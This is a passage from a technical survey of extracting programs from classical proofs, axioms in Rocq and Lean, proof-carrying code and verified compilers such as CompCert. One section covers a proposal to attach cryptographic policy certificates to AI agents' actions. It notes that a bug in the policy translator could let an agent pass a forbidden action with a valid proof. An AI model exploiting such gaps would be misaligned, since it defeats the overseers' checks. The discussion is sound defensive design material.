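- "And" and "for every" stay as they are, and "not" becomes R-not.

If classical arithmetic proves a formula, constructive arithmetic proves its translation, whatever R is. Now suppose that we have a classical proof of "there is an x with f(x) = 0", where f is a computable function of a simple kind. After some simplification, the translated theorem is

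(for every x, f(x) = 0 implies R) implies R.

Friedman's trick is to let R be the theorem itself, "there is a y with f(y) = 0". The part in brackets becomes "for every x, if f(x) = 0 then there is a y with f(y) = 0", which is true because we can take y = x. This gives a constructive proof of R, and ordinary extraction then yields the number. Miquel shows that this method and extraction with call/cc are essentially the same for such theorems. A proof of "A implies R" is a function from A to the final result, which is what a continuation is, so the translation passes continuations as ordinary arguments.

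If R is a decidable relation between two numbers, a correct witness y can always be recovered from a classical proof in arithmetic that "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)". Friedman extended this result to much stronger systems, including Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. Many important claims about software have this form. One is "for every input there is a number of steps after which this program has stopped", so even a classical proof of termination contains a way to compute how long the program will run.

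If the theorem is true, trying y = 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find a witness without extraction. Avigad aims for an algorithm more informative than this blind search. In Miquel's example, blind search finds the smallest solution, x = 667, after 668 attempts, while the extracted program needed eleven to find a larger one.

Markov's principle makes blind search a rule of logic. Its program tests 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds an n for which P(n) holds. It returns only an answer that the test has confirmed, so it never has to retract one. Nothing limits how long the search takes, and the only reason to expect it to stop is the assumption that P(n) cannot fail for every n. Russian constructivists accepted the principle, but Brouwer's followers did not. Blind search is unnecessary, however, when the assumption has a proof in constructive arithmetic. Avigad explains how an interpretation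 due to Kurt Gödel turns a proof of "for every x, it is not the case that there is no y with R(x, y)" into a function that computes a suitable y from each x.

Outside this class, extraction can fail. Miquel's example is the formula "there is an x such that either x = 1 and C is true, or x = 0 and C is false". It has a one-line classical proof by excluded middle on C. Anyone who reliably extracted the right x would learn whether C is true, and C could be an undecidable statement or the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. With the call/cc version of excluded middle, the program returns 0 and keeps that answer unless somebody produces a proof of C, and no test can expose a wrong answer. The theorem about irrational powers is also outside the class, because "a is irrational" is a claim about infinitely many fractions.

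A program obtained from such a proof can still be used to search for a witness. Miquel's "method of the kamikaze" prints each witness the program proposes and then treats it as wrong, which forces the program to jump back and propose another. Miquel proves that, for any condition in the language of arithmetic, a correct witness appears after finitely many steps. But nobody can tell which of the printed numbers is correct, and after printing it the program may loop, print more numbers or crash.

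### Running the axiom of choice

One form of choice requires no additional axiom. By the rules of the previous section, a constructive proof that for every x there is a y with some property is a function. For each x, it returns a pair whose first part is the y, so the proof already contains the choice function. This does not work for classical existence claims, because their proofs need not supply a y.

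Krivine (2020), in *A Program for the Full Axiom of Choice*, notes that nearly all applications in physics, probability and statistics rely on dependent choice. There are two kinds of program for it. The first, bar recursion, is an ordinary function that needs no special instructions. Spector introduced it in 1962, and Berardi, Bezem and Coquand turned it into the first program for dependent choice in 1998. It works only if the programming language has no instructions beyond call/cc, which Krivine considers a severe restriction. Programs of the second kind allow richer languages but need an extra instruction, such as a clock or `quote`, which returns a number encoding the rest of the computation. Miquel warns that with `quote`, the witness may depend on the larger program in which the proof runs.

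Powell describes an algorithm that builds the infinite sequence step by step. Its result is an approximation good enough for the question at hand, and no program ever holds the whole sequence. Programs that formal methods extract from such proofs can also be very large. One of the first, from a proof of Higman's lemma (a theorem about sequences of words), took up 12 megabytes of code, according to Powell.

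A program for the full axiom of choice took longer to find. The first, by Krivine, needs an instruction that splits a run into three branches. The theory guarantees that at least two branches lead to the right number, but not which two, so the computer takes the number that at least two return. This works when the problem has exactly one solution. If a computable function has several zeros, one can first replace it with another function whose only zero is the smallest of them. Krivine calls the program "rather complicated" and hopes for simpler ones.

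For theorems of arithmetic there is a much easier route, as Krivine also explains. Gödel had shown that every universe of sets contains a smaller one, the constructible sets, which has the same natural numbers and in which the axiom of choice holds. Restricting a proof of an arithmetical theorem to the constructible sets therefore removes its use of choice, and extraction can start from the new proof. So choice is never essential for proving a theorem about what a program does with finite data, which is a claim about numbers, although it may shorten the proof. Krivine set out to solve the harder problem of transforming the program after the proof has been lost, and compares the difference to modifying software with or without its source code.

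### Axioms that conflict

An axiom added to a proof assistant may contradict the rest of the logic. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that axioms that are harmless individually can be inconsistent together.

The known case in Rocq, then called Coq, involved excluded middle, a strong form of choice, and impredicative Set. A category of types is impredicative if one can define a type in it by quantifying over all its types, including the one being defined. Rocq's category of propositions, Prop, is impredicative, so "for every proposition P, P implies P" is itself a proposition. Set, the category of data, was also impredicative in early versions of Coq.

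In an impredicative category, excluded middle implies that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. This is harmless in Prop, because programs never inspect proofs. Excluded middle by itself applies only to Prop, but choice can convert the proposition "P or not P" into a data value with a readable tag, which gives an excluded middle for data. If Set is also impredicative, the same argument implies that any two values of the same data type are equal, so true equals false and the system is inconsistent. Coq's developers responded by making Set predicative by default, though a command-line option restores the old behaviour. With the default setting, Coq's core logic has a model in ordinary set theory with choice and some very large sets, and excluded middle holds in that model. Monniaux and Boulmé think it unlikely that anyone would exploit such a paradox by accident, but they consider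 the episode a reason for caution.

Axioms can also imply one another. Lean has no separate axiom of excluded middle. Its library, in documentation published by the Verified zkEVM project, derives the principle from choice together with extensionality, the rule that functions with the same values are equal and that equivalent propositions are equal. This is Diaconescu's theorem. Given a proposition P, form two sets of truth values:

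- U contains x if x = true or P holds.
- V contains x if x = false or P holds.

Neither U nor V is empty, so the axiom of choice gives an element u of U and an element v of V. If u is not true or v is not false, P must hold. Otherwise u = true and v = false, so u and v differ. If P held, U and V would both contain both truth values, so they would be equal by extensionality, and choice would have given the same element for each. So in this case P is false. Either way, we have "P or not P".

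### Classical logic in verified software

Proofs about verified software still use classical logic freely. For example, CompCert is a C compiler with a Rocq proof that the code it generates behaves only as the source program allows. Its developers assume excluded middle outright, and the comments in CompCert's *Whole-program behaviors* show where they need it.

That file defines four possible outcomes for a program. It can terminate with an exit code, run forever without further input or output, perform input and output forever, or go wrong by reaching a state from which it cannot continue. A theorem states that every program has at least one of these outcomes. According to the comments, its proof requires excluded middle and an axiom of description, which lets one obtain an object from a proof that it exists.

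The proof uses excluded middle to separate programs that stop from those that run forever. Deciding which programs stop is the halting problem, so no constructive proof could provide the correct label for every program. The theorem establishes only that one of the four labels is correct.

The description axiom is needed for programs that perform input and output forever, described in the comments as the most difficult part. The proof starts from the fact that the program can continue from any state it reaches to another state, producing at least one event, such as printing a character, on the way. From this fact, the proof must construct a single infinite sequence of events. The sequence is data in Rocq, but the starting fact is a proposition, and Rocq does not normally allow extracting data from a proposition. The proof therefore uses the description axiom to obtain a particular next state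 and particular events each time, and joins the events into one sequence, which is essentially dependent choice.

The CompCert proof uses classical logic again to carry guarantees from the compiled program back to the source. One lemma assumes that not every point in a certain run of a source program is safe, and concludes that the program gets stuck at some point. Going from "not every point is safe" to "some point is not safe" is a classical step.

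The compiler still runs, because none of this reasoning is part of it. It consists of ordinary Rocq functions that transform programs. The theorems are about these functions, and extraction deletes the proofs. *Module Divergence*, a Rocq file on Leroy's website, contains both runnable functions and proofs. One of the functions is an interpreter for a small language. It takes a limit on the number of steps, called fuel. If the fuel runs out, the interpreter returns "none", which could mean that the program runs forever or that it needs more fuel. The file then imports excluded middle and description as axioms to prove theorems about programs that run forever.

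A short Rocq script from Saarland University shows how similar a proof of existence and a computation can look. Its first lemma states that any run stops, reaches a state where it waits for an outside event, or goes on forever. This is an unremarkable theorem that uses the ordinary "or" and excluded middle. The second version has almost the same statement, but it replaces the ordinary "or" and "there is" with versions that count as data, so it has the type of a function that takes a state and returns the correct case. Rocq accepts the definition because axioms supply the missing pieces, but if anyone could run the function, it would solve the halting problem.

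The Lean version of CompCert relies on choice in the same way. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed AI agents that translated CompCert's core from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. It lists four axioms in the original: excluded middle, indefinite description, functional extensionality and proof irrelevance. (Monniaux and Boulmé's 2022 list omits indefinite description, although the file on program behaviours imports it.) The port replaces these with Lean's three standard axioms: choice, the rule that equivalent propositions are equal, and a rule about quotients from which Lean derives functional extensionality. An automated audit of 75,348 declarations found no other axioms.

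Choosing infinitely many events took new work in Lean, because Lean 4.33 has no built-in type of infinite data like Rocq's. The agents represented an infinite trace as a function from positions to events. Their proof repeatedly chooses another stretch of the run that contains at least one event, then joins the stretches into one such function. The resulting compiler produces working Linux programs and passed all 139 applicable tests from CompCert's small test suite. Lean keeps the proof's choices out of the program, because definitions that take their data from choice must be marked `noncomputable` and are not compiled.

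Nonconstructive reasoning causes trouble only when a proof has to do the computing. This happens when somebody extracts a program from the proof, as with the halving function, or when the kernel must evaluate a definition to check a proof and reaches an axiom that has no definition. It also happens when the specification requires an object that nobody knows how to compute. Classical logic proves that |x − 1000| has a lowest value, and Miquel's program used that fact to find a correct answer without finding the lowest point. A program that must choose the action with the highest utility cannot do this, because it has to return the maximum.

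## Machine code that carries its own safety proof

A proof can be useful even if nobody runs it as a program. Someone who receives software from a stranger can demand a proof that it is safe and check the proof before running the software. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, showed how to do this for machine code, the instructions a processor executes directly. They called the method proof-carrying code.

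Their main example was the packet filter, a short routine that an application installs in the core of an operating system to decide which network packets the application should receive. A filter runs on every arriving packet, so it should be fast, but faulty code inside the core can read or overwrite anything. Operating systems therefore interpreted filters written in a restricted language and checked their memory accesses as they ran, which was slow. A digital signature would avoid the delay, but it establishes only who sent the code, not whether the code is safe.

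### Dividing the work

The consumer, here the operating system, publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a generator, a program that computes a verification condition from machine code. It also contains the rules of logic and arithmetic that a proof may use, and a precondition describing the state in which the consumer will start the code.

The producer runs the generator on its code, proves the resulting formula, and sends the code with the proof. The consumer runs the generator again on the code it received and checks that the proof proves the formula this produces. Without this second run, a producer could send a valid proof about some other program. If the check succeeds, the consumer can run the code as often as it likes without run-time checks.

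Rice's theorem implies that no checker can decide by itself, for every program, whether it is safe. In proof-carrying code, the code's producer has to find the safety proof, including the loop invariants and the rule to apply at each step. No method finds a proof for every safe program. The checker only confirms that each step follows a permitted rule.

Necula and Lee used the Curry–Howard correspondence to check proofs. They wrote the formula to be proved as a type and its proof as an expression in a small typed language called LF, so checking the proof meant checking the type of the expression. Their checker was about five pages of C. Their theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find the proof for a packet filter, and the checker took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check it.

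A producer who cannot find a safety proof can change the program instead. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) gives the example of inserting a test before an array access. The test slows the program slightly but makes the access easy to prove safe.

### The array sum, one instruction at a time

Necula and Lee (1998), in *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler*, compiled almost the same array-sum loop as the one in the first section. With readable names for the registers (the processor's storage slots), the machine code is:

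```
1        s := 0
2        i := 0
  loop:  (invariant: i ≥ 0)
3        if i ≥ n, go to line 9
4        t := a + 4·i
5        i := i + 1
6        t := memory[t]
7        s := s + t
8        go to loop
9        return s
```

Each element takes four bytes, so element i is at address a + 4i. If the array 1, 2, 3, 4 starts at address 1000, its elements are at 1000, 1004, 1008 and 1012. The compiler has moved the increment of `i` ahead of the load on line 6, which is safe because `t` already holds the address to load from.

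Suppose the policy allows the program to read only from the array. The precondition is then that readable(a + 4k) is true for every k with 0 ≤ k < n. The policy has no postcondition, so it doesn't require the answer to be right.

The generator starts at the last instruction and works backwards. For an assignment, it applies Hoare's rule by replacing the register with the assigned expression in the next line's condition. For a load, it does the same and also requires the address to be readable. For a conditional jump, it requires the target line's condition if the test succeeds and the next line's condition if the test fails.

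After line 8, execution returns to the top of the loop, whose condition depends on line 8. The generator cannot resolve this circular dependency, so the producer has to supply the invariant, which serves as the condition at the top of the loop.

| Line | Instruction | What must hold just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | return s | nothing |
| 8 | go to loop | i ≥ 0 |
| 7 | s := s + t | i ≥ 0 |
| 6 | t := memory[t] | readable(t) and i ≥ 0 |
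| 5 | i := i + 1 | readable(t) and i + 1 ≥ 0 |
| 4 | t := a + 4·i | readable(a + 4i) and i + 1 ≥ 0 |
| 3 | if i ≥ n, go to line 9 | if i < n, then readable(a + 4i) and i + 1 ≥ 0 |
| 2 | i := 0 | 0 ≥ 0 |
| 1 | s := 0 | 0 ≥ 0 |

The verification condition has two parts. First, the precondition must imply 0 ≥ 0, so that the invariant holds on entry. Second, for every i, the precondition and i ≥ 0 together must imply the condition at line 3. The precondition can be assumed there because the producer lists the registers that the loop changes, and `a` and `n` are not among them. The generator checks this list against the code. The consumer doesn't have to trust the invariant either, because a false one would make the verification condition unprovable.

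Each step of the proof now corresponds to particular instructions:

| Instruction | What the proof must establish | How |
|---|---|---|
| line 2, entering the loop | 0 ≥ 0 | arithmetic |
| line 6, the load | readable(a + 4i) | the precondition with k = i, using i ≥ 0 from the invariant and i < n from the test on line 3 |
| lines 5 and 8, going round again | i + 1 ≥ 0 | add 1 to both sides of i ≥ 0, then use 1 ≥ 0 |

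The example treats registers as ordinary integers, but Necula and Lee's rules describe 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around. Under those rules, even proving x + y − y = x requires evidence that x is a legal register value.

Suppose somebody changes line 3 to "if i > n, go to line 9". The condition at line 3 now requires readable(a + 4i) whenever i ≤ n. The attached proof uses i < n, which the new formula does not provide, so the check fails. No other proof would work, because the precondition does not cover i = n. On the array above, the altered program would read address 1016, just past the end.

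If somebody instead changes line 7 to `s := s − t`, the conditions in the table stay the same because none of them mentions `s`. The old proof still checks, but the program returns −10 instead of 10. Felty (2002), in *An Introduction to Proof-Carrying Code*, notes more generally that code corrupted on the way to the consumer is still safe if the proof checks, though it may no longer do its job.

Deleting line 5 changes i + 1 ≥ 0 to i ≥ 0 in the formula, so the check would reject the old proof. But a new proof is easy to write, and the program then reads the first element forever without breaking the policy. The policy for packet filters allowed only forward jumps, which ruled out endless loops.

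Necula and Lee prove that if the formula is provable and the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, then at every point the program has either returned or can take another step without violating a safety check. If the operating system passed n = 5 with a four-element array, the precondition would be false and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Felty notes that the consumer must therefore check the precondition before every run, but needs to check the proof only once.

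### Filters and a certifying compiler

To test the method, Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters by hand for the DEC Alpha processor and ran them on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. IP, ARP and TCP in the table are network protocols.

| Packets that the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check the proof (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
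| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The filters ran about ten times as fast as filters in the standard interpreted language, about twice as fast as filters in a safe subset of the language Modula-3, and about 25% faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts run-time checks into machine code. For the fourth filter, the time saved by faster execution made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took under half a minute.

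Hand-written assembly code probably accounts for part of the advantage over the interpreter and Modula-3. The comparison with fault isolation is fairer, because Necula and Lee added run-time checks to the same hand-written code. In that test they let the filter read the whole 2,048-byte block containing the packet, which is a weaker guarantee.

None of the four filters contains a loop. Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction checksum routine that does contain one, and it ran twice as fast as the operating system's C version. But they had to write the routine's invariants by hand, and they named finding invariants as the main obstacle to automatic proof.

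Their 1998 compiler, Touchstone, removed much of this obstacle for one class of properties. It translates a type-safe subset of C into optimized Alpha code and supplies an invariant for each loop. It derives the invariants from the types of the variables and from variables that only increase, such as `i` in the array sum. In the real example, the invariant also states that `s` is an integer. A theorem prover then finds the proof. The prover should always succeed because the compiler removes a bounds check only after establishing that it is redundant, so the prover only has to repeat the compiler's reasoning.

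On eight test programs, Touchstone's code was on average about 10% faster than the GNU compiler's and 12% slower than the manufacturer's compiler's, both with full optimization. The proofs were about two and a half times the size of the code. Finding them took 22% of the total time and checking them about 3%. In two of the programs, array positions depended on data in other tables, so the compiler had to leave some run-time checks in place.

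Touchstone checks the output of each compilation, whereas others have proved compilers correct once for all inputs. Checking each output is easier, and most changes to the compiler require no change to the programs that do the checking. Necula and Lee developed the optimizing compiler in only three person-months, reusing the generator, theorem prover and proof checker from their earlier system. But the guarantee is weaker, because the proof establishes that the compiled code respects its types and accesses only the memory it is allowed to, not that it computes the same result as the source. During development, the checks caught many compiler errors and missed only one, which produced wrong but type-safe code.

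The same method could certify that the array-sum program meets its whole specification. The policy would then require s = T(n) on return, where T(n) is the total of the first n elements, and the producer would have to supply and prove the invariant s = T(i). Touchstone cannot do this because that invariant does not follow from types or steadily growing counters.

### Who checks the generator?

In the array example, the consumer relied on the generator to put readable(t) into the condition for line 6. If a bug had left it out, the program that reads past the end of the array would have passed with a valid proof of the wrong formula. Appel (2001) points out in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that the generator in a commercial version of the system was 23,000 lines of C, and all of that code was in the trusted base. The trusted base also included the rules about types, whose soundness people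 had checked only by hand.

Typed assembly language, which Greg Morrisett and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, does not need the generator. Ordinary compilers check the types in the source program and then discard them. A type-preserving compiler translates the types along with the code at every stage, so the final assembly code includes types for its registers. For example, a type might specify that register 3 points to a pair of integers whenever the program reaches a certain point. The consumer type-checks the assembly code and therefore doesn't have to trust the compiler.

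A register's type has to change as the program runs, because a register such as `t` in the array sum holds an address and then an element. Morrisett's type system allows this, but Necula and Lee objected that it could not establish memory safety once a compiler had removed the bounds checks. The consumer must also trust the typing rules, the type checker and the assembler that turns the typed code into machine code.

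Appel's answer was to remove from the trusted base everything that someone could prove instead. In foundational proof-carrying code, the consumer publishes a formal semantics of the processor, written in a general mathematical logic with a few axioms of arithmetic. The semantics defines when one state of the registers r and memory m can lead to another, r′ and m′. For the load on line 6, it requires:

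- r′(t) = m(r(t)), so the register receives the contents of the address
- readable(r(t))
- every other register keeps its value, apart from the one that records the current instruction
- m′ = m.

If the address is not readable, no r′ and m′ satisfy this definition, so the state has no successor. A real processor would read the address anyway, but Appel deliberately omits that step. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a successor.

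The producer must prove that the program is safe in this sense wherever the consumer loads it in memory. No generator is involved, and the producer must prove the rules for working backwards through instructions, and the rules about types, as lemmas. The proof for a loop is by induction on the number of steps, with hypotheses such as "whenever the program reaches the top of the loop, i ≥ 0". Appel's logic allows double-negation elimination, so the proofs can be classical, but he reports that they need neither extensionality nor the general axiom of choice.

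This design shrinks the trusted base but requires much more proof work. By 2001 the project had about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs and still had no finished account of data that programs can overwrite. Its definition of a type required the set of all types to be larger than itself, a problem that had blocked the team for over a year. According to Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* page, the project had all the pieces in place by 2005. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002), the checker and the definition of safety totaled fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code. For comparison, in *JVM TCB* (2002), Appel and Wang measured between 36,000 and 229,000 trusted lines in several systems for running Java.

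A second solution keeps the generator but proves it correct. Klein, Nanz and colleagues used Isabelle to prove a generator sound for a family of languages and policies, and tried it on a simple assembly language with a policy that forbids arithmetic overflow.

### Certificates for the actions of AI agents

In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (June 2026), the computer scientist Murdoch Gabbay proposed applying the idea to AI agents that act on someone's behalf, for example by approving an invoice. The agent would attach to each important action a short cryptographic proof that the action satisfies a formal policy, and the receiving system would reject the action if the proof failed.

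The method first turns the policy into arithmetic, with 0 standing for true and any positive number for false. The statement x = y becomes (x − y)², which is 0 exactly when they are equal. "A and B" becomes the sum of their values, and "A or B" becomes the product. A comparison such as x ≤ 100 becomes 0 if it holds and 1 if it does not.

Suppose a policy requires an invoice total T to equal price p times quantity q, and also requires either that T is at most 100 or that a manager has approved the invoice (m = 1). The policy becomes

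(T − p·q)² + L·(m − 1)²,

where L is 0 if T ≤ 100 and 1 otherwise. For three items at 20 and a total of 60, the value is 0, and the action complies. For three items at 50 and a total of 150 without approval (m = 0), the value is 0 + 1·1 = 1, and it does not.

The agent then produces a cryptographic proof that it has values for which the expression is 0. The proof is short, and the receiver can check it without repeating the agent's computation. In some versions, the receiver never sees the private values.

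Policies can also involve recursive calculations. Gabbay's example is a table of powers in which each entry points to the entry it depends on, so 2² = 4 refers to 2¹ = 2, which refers to 2⁰ = 1. Although 2² = 4 is correct, a table with only that entry fails because the evidence for it is missing.

Necula and Lee's proof covers every run of a program from an allowed starting state, and the consumer must have the code. Gabbay's certificate covers a single action, not the agent that chose it, so it works for agents whose internals nobody can inspect, including large neural networks, but provides no evidence about the agent's next action. It also depends on cryptographic assumptions and allows a small probability that a false proof passes, whereas Necula and Lee's check uses no cryptography.

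At the time of the paper, Gabbay was still working on an implementation and listed measuring the overhead of producing proofs as future work. According to the paper, a certificate would establish only that the action satisfies the policy as translated into arithmetic. It would not show that the policy is sensible. The translation must also be correct, so the program that performs it has the same role as the generator in proof-carrying code. A bug in that program could let an agent attach a valid proof to an action that the policy forbids.

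## Compilers proved to preserve meaning

Touchstone's certificates covered only safety, so the compiler could still turn a correct array sum into safe code that returns the wrong total. The proof about the C function would remain valid but be of little use, because the processor runs the compiled code. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, calls a compiler verified if it comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the semantics of the source program prescribes. This property is called semantic preservation.

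### A compiler for sums

*Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions* (McCarthy and Painter, 1967) gave the first proof that a compiler preserves meaning. The compiler handled expressions made of constants, variables and addition, such as (x + 3) + (x + (y + 2)). McCarthy and Painter intended the proof as a prototype and ultimately wanted computers to check proofs that compilers are correct. Their target machine had registers, according to *Compiling a 50-Year Journey* (Hutton and Bahr, 2017), and the argument is shorter for a stack machine.

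A stack is a pile of numbers that the machine changes only at the top. This machine has three instructions. `push n` puts the number n on top, `load x` puts the value of the variable x on top, and `add` removes the top two numbers and puts their sum in their place. The compiler has one line for each kind of expression:

```
compile(n)     = push n
compile(x)     = load x
compile(a + b) = compile(a); compile(b); add
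```

Here is the compiled code for McCarthy and Painter's example, running with x = 4 and y = 5. The top of the stack is on the right.

| Instruction | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| load x | 4 |
| push 3 | 4, 3 |
| add | 7 |
| load x | 7, 4 |
| load y | 7, 4, 5 |
| push 2 | 7, 4, 5, 2 |
| add | 7, 4, 7 |
| add | 7, 11 |
| add | 18 |

We want to prove that for every expression e, running compile(e) on an empty stack leaves the value of e as the only number on the stack. Induction on the structure of e is the natural method, but it fails here in the case a + b. In that case we may assume the claim for a and for b. By assumption, the code for a turns the empty stack into a stack containing only the value of a. The code for b then starts on a non-empty stack, and the assumption about b covers only empty stacks.

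The solution is to prove the stronger statement that, for every expression e and every stack S, running compile(e) on S pushes the value of e and leaves the rest of the stack unchanged. The induction now has three cases.

*Constants.* `push n` puts n on top of S, and n is the value of the expression.

*Variables.* `load x` puts the value of x on top of S.

For a sum a + b, let A be the value of a and B the value of b. By the assumption about a, the code for a turns the stack S into S, A. By the assumption about b, the code for b turns S, A into S, A, B. Then `add` turns S, A, B into S, A + B, and A + B is the value of a + b.

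The original claim is the case where S is the empty stack. The proof for sums also needs a small lemma, that running one piece of code followed by another is the same as running the first and then running the second on the resulting stack. In a proof assistant, this lemma must be proved too, by induction on the length of the first piece.

Each line of the compiler corresponds to one case of the proof, so a mistake in a line makes its case fail. If the language also had subtraction and the compiler translated a − b with the code for b before the code for a, the machine would compute b − a and the subtraction case would fail. The case for sums requires `add` to mean the same as + in the source language. If + is ordinary addition and the machine wraps round at 2³², the theorem is false for large numbers.

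### The theorem and its escape clause

Every expression in the toy language has exactly one value, so the theorem only has to compare two numbers. A C program may run forever, perform input and output, or do something the C standard leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. CompCert's theorem therefore compares behaviours, where a behaviour is the sequence of observable events, such as printing a character, and how the run ends, if it does.

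The theorem, as Wang and colleagues state it for the current version, applies whenever compile(p) = OK(a), meaning that the compiler accepted the source program p and produced the assembly program a. For each behaviour of a, either p has the same behaviour, or p has a behaviour that matches it up to some point and then goes wrong. So if p cannot go wrong, the C semantics permits everything that a can do.

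Suppose a program prints "start" and then calls the array sum on a four-element array with n = 5. The last pass of the loop reads outside the array, which is undefined behavior. The compiled program must still print "start", but after that it may return a plausible total, crash or do anything else without violating the theorem. To preserve the error, the compiler would have to add a run-time check to every array access. The clause also lets the compiler delete a read whose result is unused without first proving that the read is legal.

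A guarantee about the compiled code therefore requires a proof that the source program never has undefined behavior. The Software Foundations proof of the array sum includes one.

The theorem is also limited because it applies only when the compiler returns OK. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so only experience shows whether a verified compiler is useful.

Semantic preservation also covers only behavior that the semantics describes. *The Ethical Compiler* (Bowman, 2025) discusses a program that overwrites a password in memory after its last use. Since the program never reads that memory again, the overwrite makes no difference in the semantics of C, and a correct compiler may remove it, leaving the password in memory. In another example, a programmer writes a cryptographic routine to take the same time whatever the key, and a correct optimization makes one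 branch faster than the other.

### Forward and backward simulation

Compiler proofs usually proceed step by step. In the array sum, we can treat `s = s + a[i]` as one step of the C program, while the compiled code takes three: `t := a + 4·i`, `t := memory[t]` and `s := s + t`. To compare the two runs, the proof defines when a source state matches a machine state. Here they match if the registers hold the values of the variables, the memories agree, and the machine is at the first instruction for the source program's next statement.

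A forward simulation is a matching relation with three properties:

- The starting states match.
- If a source state matches a machine state and the source program takes a step, the machine can take one or more steps that produce the same events and reach a state matching the new source state.
- Matching final states give the same result.

We can match any run of the source program with a run of the compiled code by applying the middle property repeatedly. So every behaviour of the source program that doesn't go wrong is also a behaviour of the compiled program.

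But the theorem goes the other way, from compiled code to source. If compiled code chose at random between returning the right total and returning 0, it could do everything the source program does, so a forward simulation would exist, but it could also return 0 when the source program would not. A backward simulation rules this out by matching each step of the machine to steps of the source program. It is usually harder to construct, because after the first of the three instructions above, the machine is in a state that corresponds to no point in the C program.

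If the compiled code is deterministic, meaning that only one run is possible, a forward simulation is enough. Suppose the source program cannot go wrong. It has at least one behaviour (CompCert needs excluded middle to prove this), and by the forward simulation the compiled code has that behaviour too. Since the compiled code has no other behaviour, the source program permits everything it does. If the program takes input, the compiled code has to be deterministic only once the outside world's responses are fixed, and the source program must be able to continue with any response the compiled code might receive.

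C is not deterministic. In `f() + g()`, C allows either function to run first. If `f` prints A and `g` prints B, the source program can print AB or BA, but the compiled program prints only one of these. No forward simulation exists, because the compiled code cannot reproduce both runs. CompCert's developers therefore use a backward simulation to prove that the step that fixes the order of evaluation is correct, and forward simulations for later passes.

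Optimizations that delete instructions create another difficulty, because a source step may match no machine step. If the proof allowed this without limit, a source program that looped forever on deleted instructions would match a compiled program that had already stopped. The proof must therefore name a quantity that decreases with each unmatched step and cannot decrease forever, as n − i did in the termination proof for the array sum.

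Simulations compose. If one pass translates program p into q and another translates q into r, we can say that a state of p matches a state of r when some state of q matches both. If both relations are forward simulations, so is the combined one. Proof engineers can therefore prove each pass correct separately and combine the results into one theorem. This theorem involves only the first and last languages, so nobody has to trust the definitions of the languages in between. A mistake in those definitions might make a pass impossible to prove correct, but it could not make the final theorem false.

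### CompCert

CompCert, which Leroy and his colleagues developed, applies this method to a large subset of C. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, gives a reason why compilers suit this treatment: they are complicated programs with a simple specification. The main stages are:

| Language produced | What changes |
|---|---|
| Clight | expressions no longer have side effects, and the order of evaluation is fixed |
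| C#minor | operations no longer depend on C types, so `a[i]` becomes a load from address a + 4i |
| Cminor | variables whose address the program uses get a place in memory |
| CminorSel | operations become ones that the processor has |
| RTL | the code becomes a graph of simple instructions with unlimited registers |
| LTL | each value gets a real register or a place on the stack |
| Linear | the graph becomes a list of instructions with jumps |
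| Mach | each function's area of the stack gets an exact layout |
| Assembly | the instructions become those of a particular processor |

Most optimizations work on RTL, where a program's state consists mainly of its position in the graph and the contents of its registers and memory.

The first verified version took about three person-years over five years and contained 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to Wang and colleagues. The parts of version 3.17 that they translated contain about 149,000 lines. Proofs can be much longer than the code. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (Monniaux and Six, 2021) gives the example of inlining, which replaces a call to a function with the function's body. The pass has about 560 lines of code, but its proof has about 2,100 because merging two functions also rearranges their areas of memory.

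C is officially defined in English, so its formal semantics could also be wrong. Sandrine Blazy, who developed CompCert with Leroy, told ETAPS, a group of software conferences, that the semantics is part of the specification and needs its own validation. The team wrote the semantics in several styles, proved the versions equivalent, and tested it.

### Checking each translation

Instead of proving a pass correct for all programs, compiler developers can leave it unproved and have the compiler check its output each time, a technique called translation validation. A single proof that the checker accepts only correct translations is enough for the theorem to hold, because a rejected translation makes the compilation fail and the theorem covers only successful compilations.

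Monniaux and Six use this technique for a pass that copies parts of a program, for example to separate the first pass of a loop from the rest. Take the array-sum loop as a graph of four instructions:

```
1: if i < n go to 2, else go to 4
2: s := s + a[i]; go to 3
3: i := i + 1; go to 1
4: return s
```

The unproved routine adds copies of the first three and makes the program start at 5:

```
5: if i < n go to 6, else go to 4
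6: s := s + a[i]; go to 7
7: i := i + 1; go to 1
```

It also returns a map f from each instruction to its original, so f(5) = 1, f(6) = 2 and f(7) = 3, while f leaves 1 to 4 as they are. The checker confirms that every instruction does the same as its original and that f maps the instructions that can come next to those that can follow the original. Instruction 7 goes to 1, and its original, 3, also goes to 1, so 7 passes. If the routine had sent 7 to 2 by mistake, the program would skip a test of i < n, but the checker would reject the program because f(2) is not 1.

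The proof that the checker is sound is a simulation in which each step of one program matches exactly one step of the other. Two states match if they have the same registers and memory, and f maps the position in the new program to the position in the old one. The proof doesn't depend on any facts about loops, so the same checker works for any pass that only copies instructions. A bug in the unproved routine can make the program slower but not wrong.

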